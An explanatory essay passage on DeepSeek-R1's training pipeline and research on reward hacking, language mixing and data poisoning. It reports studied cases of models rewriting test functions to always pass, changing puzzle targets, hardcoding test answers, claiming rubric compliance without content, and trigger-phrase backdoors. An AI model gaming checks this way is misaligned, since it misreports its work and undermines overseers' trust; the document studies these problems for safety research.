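The published account describes the filters but does not give the share of outputs that each one removed or the share of flawed outputs that remained. Without the second figure, readers cannot calculate the contamination rate. If one in a thousand of the reasoning examples contained an exploit or an invalid argument, the dataset would have included more than 600 such examples.

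The number of examples that came from each prompt is also unclear, and it can change the contamination rate considerably. RL used about 26,000 maths questions, while the SFT dataset contains about 395,000 maths examples. If all of these had come from the RL questions, each question would have supplied 15 on average. But the developers also added an unknown number of new questions. They say they kept the correct responses to each prompt and mention no cap on how many, so easy questions may have supplied a disproportionate share of the data.

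Stricter selection would probably have been affordable. Creating the SFT datasets took about 5,000 of the 147,000 GPU-hours spent on R1-Zero, the datasets and R1, or about $10,000 of $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. If sampling accounted for most of the dataset cost, doubling the number of samples or running a second checker on the accepted ones would have added only a few percent to the total. These figures exclude human checking, which would have been harder to expand.

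### Restarting from the base model

According to the supplement, both SFT stages fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, and the main text describes the larger dataset as a way to retrain that model. Marjanović and colleagues also stress that the later SFT stage "starts anew" from the base. Other summaries leave this out. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) describes a pipeline that alternates between SFT and RL without specifying which weights the later SFT stage started from, so a reader could easily assume that one set of weights passed through every stage.

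Suppose that R1-Zero had learned to guess on multiple-choice questions and then justify the guess. To pass from R1-Zero to R1, the habit would have had to survive the filtering and rewriting of the cold-start data, then the RL that produced Dev2, and then the selection of the larger dataset. It could have reached Dev3 only through that dataset, because Dev3 did not start from the weights of R1-Zero, Dev1 or Dev2.

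The final model still depends on the earlier ones despite the restart. Dev3 had none of Dev2's RL training in its weights, yet it solved about as many medium LiveCodeBench problems as Dev2 (81.4% against 81.8%) and slightly more hard ones (33.2% against 30.4%). Some of that ability may have come from DeepSeek-V3's data or from the added problems, but the result suggests that accepted outputs can transfer most of what a long RL run achieved, and presumably the earlier model's habits as well.

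The first-person style seems to have taken this route. In DeepSeek's published maths example from the larger dataset, the model first says it is "trying to solve this problem", then questions and rechecks its steps. The style entered through the cold-start data, and Dev3 could learn it only from text. But the developers also asked for a conversational tone in the general examples, so R1's use of "I" cannot be attributed to Dev2's outputs alone.

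Even so, finding the same flaw in R1-Zero and R1 would not prove that it had passed through the datasets. Dev3 began with the same pretrained tendencies as R1-Zero, and its RL stage used the same kinds of rules for maths, code and logic, so it could have developed the flaw independently.

### One dataset, seven models

The small distilled models learned from the larger dataset too. Four of the six were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama models, and they ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while one trained directly with RL solved 47.0%.

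The small models learned from reasoning examples that came from Dev2, before R1 existed, although they are usually called distillations of R1 and DeepSeek describes R1 as their teacher. The same examples trained Dev3, so an exploit in them could have reached seven models in three unrelated families.

After this SFT, DeepSeek trained R1 further with RL. It released the small models without any RL stage because it wanted to demonstrate distillation, so they kept whatever SFT had taught them. DeepSeek noted that adding RL would substantially improve the small models, but left that work to others.

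By contrast, traits that R1 acquired in its last stage could not have reached the small models through this dataset. One example is R1's tendency to refuse some questions in a Chinese test of factual knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to safety training during the last RL stage. DeepSeek estimates that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training, instead of 63.7%.

### Reward hacking in the last stage

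In the final stage of RL, the developers kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and added two reward models for general requests, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They trained both on responses ranked by quality. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. The harmlessness model scored the whole response.

DeepSeek found that the helpfulness reward model could be exploited. A plot in the supplement shows its reward rising during training while performance on Codeforces problems falls. DeepSeek attributes such reward hacking to systematic biases or inaccuracies in the reward model. Training on the helpfulness reward can hurt coding even though the reward model never scores code for correctness, because the same weights produce both the code and the responses scored for helpfulness.

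The reward curve alone would have looked like steady progress. The problem became visible because the developers also tracked Codeforces performance, which the reward model did not control. But this is only an indirect sign and doesn't reveal which features of the responses the reward model overvalued, and DeepSeek published no examples. The helpfulness model may have been less reliable on long responses, because the developers trained it on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens but set no length limit when using it to score responses. They do not say whether this contributed.

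DeepSeek used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training against these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Shorter training gives an exploit less time to spread but does not correct the reward model. The supplement does not identify the run behind the plot, so the plot cannot show how much reward hacking, if any, remained in the released R1.

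Dev2's outputs could not have contained exploits learned from the helpfulness model, because Dev2's RL had used rules for correctness and language instead. DeepSeek also did not use the final R1 to produce another SFT dataset within this pipeline. However, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote or rewrote part of both datasets, had gone through its own post-training and could have passed on habits rewarded in that training. DeepSeek also encouraged other developers to distil R1, so anything R1 learned in its last 400 steps could enter their training data.

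### How later DeepSeek models join their stages

R1's developers excluded mathematical proofs from RL because they had no reliable way to check them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to write and judge proofs. Its developers alternated between improving the verifier and using it to improve the proof generator. A further check, called meta-verification, examined whether the faults the verifier reported were real. As the proofs became harder to assess, the developers spent more computation on verification and used the results, without human annotation, as new training labels for the verifier.

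This approach addresses a weakness of R1's filters, since a proof has to be judged by its argument and not just its final answer. It also makes the acceptance test change during training. In R1's pipeline, a faulty rule affected the outputs it accepted, but in a cycle like DeepSeekMath-V2's, a mistaken label can also affect the verifier that judges later proofs. Meta-verification is meant to catch invented faults, which would lead the verifier to reject good proofs, whereas overlooked faults would let bad proofs through.

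*DeepSeek-V4* changes the handover itself. The mixed-domain RL stage that it replaced with on-policy distillation belonged to the recipe of the previous model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). V4's student learns from its specialist teachers by minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one teacher is

D(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(y) log[π_S(y)/π_T(y)]

where π_S(y) and π_T(y) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the output y. The sum weights each output by the student's own probability, so the student pays a high price for text that it often writes and the teacher considers unlikely. It pays little for failing to reproduce everything the teacher might write. A rare exploit that the student never attempts may therefore fail to transfer, whereas a habit that the student already shows can persist if the teacher shares it.

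There is no file of accepted outputs at this handover, so developers have to apply remedies such as deletion and translation either earlier, to the teachers' SFT data and rewards, or later, to the behaviour of the finished student.

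## Why language mixing returns after it has been filtered out

DeepSeek removed mixed-language reasoning from R1's fine-tuning data twice, first by having a model translate it and later by deleting it. Mixing still reappeared when RL resumed. The filters changed the examples, but a reward for correct answers still gave full credit to reasoning in any language.

### How a reward for correct answers changes the language of reasoning

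R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on the language of its reasoning. Its base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text, which DeepSeek suggests is one cause of the mixing. A model that knows several languages will sometimes reason in a language other than the question's. GRPO then compares that output with the others in its group only on correctness.

Suppose a model answers maths questions in Ukrainian. It reasons in English 10% of the time and gets 60% of those attempts right, but only 40% of its attempts in Ukrainian. The mean reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation 0.49, so the English attempts have an average advantage of +0.36 and the Ukrainian ones −0.04. RL therefore makes English more likely, although the reward has no rule about language. If the model were equally accurate in both languages, both average advantages would be zero and training would not consistently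 favour either one.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes experiments in which this happened. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into five languages and trained small models on the translations with GRPO. The table gives some results on test problems in the training language.

| Model | Language | Accuracy before and after RL | Words in that language before and after RL |
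|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Korean | 6.6% → 46.5% | 93.7% → 14.3% |

In Llama's Ukrainian run, the switch to English and the jump in accuracy both came between steps 100 and 250. OLMo, which had trained mainly on English, switched in all five languages. But Llama improved by 16 points in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai, so a large gain did not always require a switch.

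Harder problems can trigger the switch. The Qwen model wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, but only 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems to the training set. Its accuracy on MATH500, a more difficult benchmark, was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them. Some of that difference may come from practice on harder problems.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise across checkpoints from an RL run. The run began with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on its filtered dataset. On English maths problems, 25% of responses mixed languages before RL and 100% did after 1,800 steps. At the first four checkpoints, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced them. At step 1,200 mixed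 responses scored lower (0.555 against 0.611), yet mixing continued to spread. The published shares are all multiples of 1/64, so each may be based on as few as 64 responses.

### Reward hacking or unpenalised drift

Whether language mixing counts as reward hacking depends on whether the language of the reasoning is part of the task. If the task is only to solve a maths problem, the mixing is a quirk. DeepSeek treats it this way, discussing mixing as a readability problem, while its account of reward hacking concerns the helpfulness reward model. A quirk can spread even if it doesn't help solve the problem, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful output, including those that didn't contribute to the success. In the run that Li and colleagues examined, mixing kept rising after step 1,200, which fits this explanation.

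The case for calling it reward hacking is stronger when developers want the model to reason in the user's language. In the Ukrainian experiment, the researchers wanted the model to reason in Ukrainian, but it earned more reward once it stopped doing so. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* calls its findings consistent with a "reward-shortcut hypothesis". It attributes the accuracy gains of models that switched mainly to their use of stronger English reasoning, not to better reasoning in the target language. A developer who looked only at the accuracy curve would overestimate how well such a model had learned to reason in Ukrainian. Still, its answers are correct, so it serves the user better than a model that rewrites the tests to make its program pass.

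Language mixing is more likely to return after filtering if switching languages raises the reward. Neither selection nor RL consistently favours a quirk that has no effect on correctness. But if switching makes correct answers more likely, every RL stage that rewards only correctness will favour it again. Switching appears to have helped in the Ukrainian run, while in R1-Zero it could have helped or had no effect on correctness.

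### The language consistency reward

DeepSeek's remedy was to measure the language of the reasoning during RL. The language consistency reward is

R_language = (target-language words in the chain of thought) / (all words in the chain of thought)

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward. The developers ran RL with and without this language reward on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, used the same cold-start data as R1. Without the reward, language consistency gradually declined even though that data had been cleaned. With it, consistency stayed stable, maths benchmark scores were about the same, and coding benchmark scores were slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people found the output more readable. The test covered only one small model, so it gives little indication of how much the reward reduced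 R1's performance.

Other reward designs combine language and correctness differently. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) gives a language bonus only when the answer is correct. *LANG* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 if the language, format and answer are all correct, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the three designs for outputs in the correct format, leaving out any separate format reward.

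| Output | DeepSeek | Dobler and colleagues | LANG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the target language | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, in another language | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, in the target language | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, in another language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek adds the accuracy and language rewards together, so a wrong answer in the target language gets the same reward as a correct answer in another language. When every attempt at a question is wrong, GRPO can learn only from differences in language. Dobler and colleagues report that their rule kept training stable, whereas preliminary runs in languages with little training data had collapsed or overfitted to the format reward.

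DeepSeek's reward also depends on the share of foreign words, not the number of switches. Li and colleagues tested the released R1 on Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems and found switches in 27.1% of its responses, compared with 10.9% for R1-Zero. This seems to contradict DeepSeek's account, and they suggest that always choosing the most likely token during sampling may explain it. But only 0.38% of R1's tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% of R1-Zero's. At R1's rate, switching would lower the reward by about 0.004, whereas a wrong answer lowers it by 1. The switches would matter mainly when the outputs in a group otherwise had equal rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so magnifies small differences.

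Language mixing reappeared in R1's second RL stage, particularly when the prompts were in several languages, even though the developers had filtered the preceding SFT data and kept the language reward.

DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason and even answer in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. All of R1's RL questions were in those two languages, so the language-consistency reward never trained it to reason in French, for example. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the full R1 to think in French, but it almost always thought in English.

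### Whether mixing helps reasoning

Li and colleagues argue that switching languages can help a model reason. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model that switched languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese maths problems. When they blocked English words, accuracy on the Chinese MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches had an obvious use. For instance, the English word "undefined" is a single token and less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives, which take two. They trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, then used it to block some switches and force others. This raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination.

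Li and colleagues also found evidence against mixing. On the Gaokao questions, the model did better when restricted to Chinese than when free to switch. When it changed language completely after getting stuck on a hard problem, it often still failed. They acknowledge that blocking words may itself reduce accuracy, so part of the 5.6-point loss may have nothing to do with language.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) controlled the writing system instead of the language. It tested distilled R1 models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On Hindi puzzles, forcing the models to reason in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Latin or Chinese script also improved accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, keeping to the native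 script made little difference, while forcing a different one reduced accuracy.

Allowing both Latin and Chinese script was no better than allowing only one. This suggests that the gains came from using a script the model reasons well in, rather than from mixing itself. Wang, Lange and colleagues also cite Logic-RL, a study in which responses to logic puzzles were more accurate without mixing. Li and colleagues object that this finding rests on one puzzle dataset and a smaller model, though their own tests covered only maths.

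The term "language mixing" also covers quite different behaviours. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning, mixes languages mainly by quoting a phrase from the question and then reasoning about it in English. This quoting may be harmless or useful, but a rule that rejects every mixed trace would remove it along with aimless switching.

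### What it costs to enforce one language

Qi and colleagues tested how forcing a finished model to reason in a chosen language affects its accuracy. They began its chain of thought with a sentence in that language saying that it would think in that language. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9% on AIME problems, averaged over 11 languages, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.4%. On easier grade-school problems, it rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

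Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 or 250 reasoning examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. This made it follow the requested language more often, but accuracy still suffered. Getting a model to write in a language evidently takes far less training than getting it to reason well in that language.

Longer training in the target language seems to reduce the performance lost by reasoning in it. Dobler and colleagues trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters with RL, in 11 languages. They rewarded reasoning either in English or in the language of the question. On the languages used in training, English reasoning was better by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German, and reached 6.6 points when one model trained on all the languages together.

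These averages leave out some of the hardest cases because Dobler and colleagues used the native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial traces were already in that language. They set this threshold because RL cannot reinforce a language the model never uses. They also compared reasoning in the native language with reasoning in English, so their figures do not show what a model loses when it can no longer mix languages freely.

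In the Ukrainian experiment, adding a consistency reward kept the Llama model's reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced its gain in accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for polyGRPO, a method that uses differences between reasoning languages during training. Adding a consistency reward lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. When the researchers left the language free during training and set it afterwards with an opening phrase, consistency reached 100% in ten languages, though not in Swahili, and the model still outperformed ordinary GRPO. Given these results, developers who only need readable output from the finished model may do better to control the language after RL than during it.

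The studies' findings conflict less than their headline claims suggest. Reasoning in a language the model is strong in clearly helps when it is weak in the language of the question. The evidence that switching back and forth between languages helps further comes mainly from one model on maths problems in Chinese. Enforcing one language hurts performance most on hard problems and in languages the model is weaker in, though training the model in the enforced language can reduce the loss.

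### Why filtering delays mixing but does not stop it

Filtering makes mixing rarer at the start of the next RL stage but doesn't change how that stage rewards it. Suppose a filter cuts the share of mixed outputs from 10% to 0.1%, which reduces the odds by a factor of 111. If RL then doubles the odds every 50 steps, mixing will return to 10% after about 340 steps, a fifth of the length of R1's second RL stage. The doubling rate is invented, but any steady advantage for mixed outputs would eventually reverse the filter's effect.

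Filtering could prevent language mixing from returning only if the model never produced a mixed output for RL to reinforce. That is unlikely in a large run. R1's first RL stage sampled 512 outputs per step, so even if only 0.1% were mixed, one would appear about every two steps. Filtering also doesn't remove the base model's knowledge of several languages.

Restricting which tokens the model can sample during RL can help keep it in the intended language. In the Ukrainian experiment, the researchers let the model sample only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. The model then wrote 81.9% of its words in Ukrainian, compared with 0.3% without the restriction. Its accuracy was 64.2% instead of 70.9%, still well above its starting point of 53.8%.

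Mixing can also return without further RL. Wang, Lange and colleagues found that three distilled R1 models mixed languages more on average than the models they were built from, although DeepSeek had trained them on filtered data without RL. They suspect the data was mostly in English and Chinese. Deleting traces that switch languages does not add examples of reasoning in Arabic or Hindi, so a model asked a question in those languages may switch to the languages in its training data. Preventing this would require examples in the missing languages, whereas preventing mixing from returning during RL requires a change to the reward or the sampling.

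## What a small share of exploits in fine-tuning data does

If only one example in a hundred is an exploit, a fine-tuned model may behave almost perfectly after SFT. Cheating can then increase during RL if the reward has the same loophole. The clearest evidence comes from Countdown-Code, where about 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples were exploits and RL then raised cheating to more than 80% of some models' outputs.

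### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code on a numbers game in which a model has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing several given numbers, using each exactly once. The puzzle comes as two Python files. The solution file lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the answer, and the test file contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both files.

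The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file accepts the answer. The true reward is 1 if the answer reaches the original target with the original numbers. A model can cheat by rewriting the checking function to accept any answer, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers could count exploits exactly, which is rarely possible with ordinary programming tasks. But the setup also makes cheating unusually easy. In the prompt, the researchers ask for both files, state that only a passing test earns a reward, and do not forbid changes to the test.

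To build the SFT data, the researchers sampled about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that earned the proxy reward. Fewer than 200 of these were exploits. They fine-tuned student models on this data for five passes, then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles. The RL reward combined the proxy reward with a basic reward for correct formatting, and the researchers used the true reward only for evaluation.

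### RL with and without contaminated SFT

For comparison, the researchers trained eight 3- to 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models with RL alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they could have used the loophole throughout.

After SFT on the contaminated data, the models still cheated in almost none of their outputs at the start of RL. Within about 100 steps, several had begun to exploit the test, and the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96.3% of its outputs when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. Its true reward fell as it cheated more, so the exploit replaced honest solutions the model had been able to find.

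Even a rare exploit can matter a lot in RL, because each step samples many outputs. If a model cheats in 1% of its outputs after SFT, and each RL step draws eight rollouts for each of 32 puzzles, an average step contains two or three exploits. If the model cheated in only one output in 100,000, an exploit would appear about once in 390 steps, and RL might never reinforce it. When an exploit appears, GRPO reinforces it most on puzzles that the model cannot solve. If one rollout cheats and the other seven fail, the exploit has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If the other seven solve the puzzle honestly, every advantage is zero.

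Some models cheated less after the same SFT and RL. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that differences in earlier training may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

Besides the exploits, SFT exposed the students to some 15,400 honest solutions and to o4-mini's way of reasoning, so the contrast between RL alone and SFT followed by RL doesn't by itself show that the exploits caused the hacking. A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is strong evidence that they did in that model. The researchers removed every exploit from the data, repeated the SFT and ran identical RL. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

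### How the data affects the choice of exploit

One of the published puzzles is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96. One solution is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10. After SFT and RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried a few combinations, wrote that an exhaustive search had failed, and replaced the checking function with one that always returns True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through RL alone, tried three calculations and changed the target to 175, the result of the last one.

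The two models differed in the same way across all their exploits. The 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the test file in nearly every case, while the 3-billion-parameter model always changed the target and left the test alone. Because o4-mini had cheated by tampering with the checking function, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that SFT taught a particular method as well as a tendency to cheat. The two models also differ in size, so comparing one model under both kinds of training would give stronger evidence.

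### Does the share or the number of exploits matter?

To test whether the resistant small models had simply seen too few exploits, the researchers built SFT datasets of exactly 2,000 examples and replaced honest solutions with exploits. The table shows the approximate share of outputs that were exploits after RL levelled off.

| Model | 5% exploits (100 examples) | 10% or 20% exploits (200 or 400 examples) |
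|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

More contamination made cheating start earlier in all three models. For Llama-3.2-3B it affected only the speed, while the two Qwen models also ended up cheating less with 5% exploits. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% cheating through RL alone, so SFT on data that was 95% honest may have partly protected the model, presumably by teaching it to solve more puzzles.

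Khalifa and colleagues attribute the differences to the share of exploits alone, because the dataset size stayed fixed. But at a fixed size, doubling the share also doubles the number of exploits, so this test cannot separate the two effects. Comparing it with the main experiment helps a little. Llama-3.2-3B ended below 20% after training on nearly 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 among 2,000. Fewer exploits had a larger effect when they made up a larger share of the data. However, the larger dataset also contained far more honest solutions, and training on them could have made the model less reliant on exploits.

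A well-known result on deliberate sabotage seems to suggest the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included malicious documents. The documents were designed to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

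Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their smaller models may need a higher concentration of exploits. Model size is not a convincing explanation, since Souly and colleagues poisoned a model with 600 million parameters. The trigger is a more plausible one. Consider a single kind of prompt, and let c be the share of its training examples that show the bad behaviour and p the probability that the model produces that behaviour. The average SFT loss for the choice between bad and good behaviour is

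−c log p − (1 − c) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = c. Every honest Countdown solution is an example of the alternative to cheating, so honest data lowers c. With a backdoor, every prompt that contains the trigger leads to the bad behaviour, and c is 100% however much other data there is. The model only needs enough examples to learn what the trigger is. In the fine-tuning experiment, the clean data that grew to 100,000 examples consisted of harmless requests, which do nothing to contradict the backdoor.

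The contamination rate of a whole dataset can therefore mislead developers. Suppose that 500 of 800,000 examples come from one faulty coding environment and half of those are exploits. The overall contamination rate is only 0.03%, but the rate for prompts like those in that environment is 50%. If the next RL stage uses the same environment, the model may start with a strong tendency to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

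Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that models can learn such a distinction without a planted trigger. They mixed ordinary chat examples with examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without saying so. Training on the insecure code alone makes some models misbehave far more broadly, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to at most 0.4% of general questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding examples, the rate was 22.3%. The model would therefore have looked safe in tests that used only ordinary questions. Some misalignment of this kind remained with only 5% insecure code.

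### Spread to other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether models that had learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles would cheat on ordinary programming. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano judged whether a solution was a cheat or an honest mistake. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from moderate to substantial.

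The hacking rate is the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% before SFT and RL to 38% afterward, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 4% to 41%. Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT and reached 17% only after RL. On a harder set of problems from the website LeetCode, the three models ended between 10% and 14%.

These rates leave failures out of the denominator, so they would rise if the model got worse at honest programming, even if it cheated no more often. That could hardly explain the whole change, because with the number of cheats constant, honest solutions would have to fall by about 95% for the rate to rise from 3% to 38%. The result for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is weaker evidence about the effect of contaminated data than the others, since that model also learned to cheat on the puzzles without SFT.

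The models cheated by writing stored answers into the solution, whereas the training data had shown them how to override a test file. Asked to write a function that sums the squares of a list of numbers under certain rules, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the first visible test, 14 for the second and 0 for everything else. Khalifa and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalise a disposition to cheat rather than a single trick. But the HumanEval prompt closely follows the puzzle prompt, including its statement that only a passing test earns a reward, so some of the transfer may depend on familiar wording.

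Data made up largely or entirely of exploits can have broader effects. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on deliberately written reward hacks for harmless tasks and found that the training generalised to other misaligned behaviour. Unlike in Countdown-Code, most of the examples in their dataset are exploits by design, so the results show how far cheating can generalise when exploits dominate the data, but provide no estimate of the effect of a 1% share.

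### What RL can find without help

Like the six models that stayed honest under RL alone, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were slow to learn exploits in experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI created about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has a verifier that is open to that exploit, and a secure verifier judges whether a solution is genuine. *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make the models learn the exploits through RL. The gap between the faulty and the secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and much of that gap came from honest but buggy programs that the faulty verifiers accepted. The models learned to cheat at a useful speed only when the prompt told them to look for exploits.

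The researchers then switched to SFT on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, and tested the models on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%. A developer who tested the models only by telling them to cheat would miss this difference in how readily they cheat unasked.

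In a follow-up, EleutherAI sampled thousands of outputs from GPT-OSS-20B at successive points during SFT on exploits. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning. At a later checkpoint, 16.7% of 192 exploits had no such word. The first exploits looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the verifier, and deliberate ones came later. The researchers used SFT partly because it gave a more predictable learning curve than RL.

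In its most recent experiment, EleutherAI prepared the model differently, and it did learn to cheat rapidly under RL. According to the model card for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026), the developers trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 73,000 synthetic documents about reward hacking, about 3,000 of which described the exploits in EleutherAI's own problems. They then restored its general abilities with SFT on ordinary conversations. Even when told to cheat, the model did so in only 2.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. Yet within tens of steps of GRPO, it was cheating in nearly all its attempts on problem sets rich in the three exploit types it already tended to use, but not on sets where those types were rare. The card reports no run of the original model on the same sets, so it is unclear how much the documents contributed.

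Text that only describes cheating can also have lasting effects. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned pretrained models on invented documents. Hacking increased when the documents described models that hack their rewards and decreased when they described models that do not. The change often persisted through further post-training.

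These experiments mostly use small models, and their exploits come from a stronger teacher, a hand-built collection or invented documents. In a pipeline like DeepSeek-R1's, the exploits would come from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Such a pipeline most resembles Countdown-Code when SFT restarts from the base model, because the exploit can then arrive only through the data. The experiment with leaked answers described earlier trained a model on its own outputs, but it stopped at SFT, so it cannot show what a further RL stage would have amplified.

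### Answers that claim to meet the criteria

An exploit in SFT data can be a complete cheat, such as a rewritten test file, but a sentence that a lenient judge overvalues may be enough. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended health and science questions. Each question has a rubric of weighted criteria, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, minus penalties for listed faults, divided by the total positive weight.

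In one version of the training, a larger teacher model saw each question with its rubric and was told to write answers that scored as high as possible without mentioning the rubric. The student learned these answers through SFT, seeing only the questions, and then went through RL with the rubric reward. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its responses to a set of science questions for mentioning the rubric or praising their own correctness or completeness.

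One task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The response stated that it had presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria, and it received full marks. A response from a differently trained model contained actual formulas and scored 0.648. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for bare claims. The average score of the SFT-trained model's responses fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

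By then the reward could also do much less to correct the problem. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight responses received full marks, so GRPO could not use the rubric score to distinguish a real answer from an empty one.

The differently trained model started from on-policy distillation, which, as in DeepSeek-V4, trains a student on its own responses. The teacher again saw the rubric and the student did not. For a question x, rubric r and student response y, the loss is

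Σ D(π_T(· | x, r, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_S(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁))

where the sum runs over the tokens of y, π_T and π_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. After 600 steps of the same RL, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of this model's responses. Regrading lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889.

Wang, Shi and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. The teacher was told not to mention the rubric, but it may still have added sentences claiming that its otherwise sound answers were complete. SFT trains the student to reproduce these sentences, and RL then reinforces them because the judge wrongly credits them as content. By contrast, on-policy distillation does not train the student to copy whole answers.

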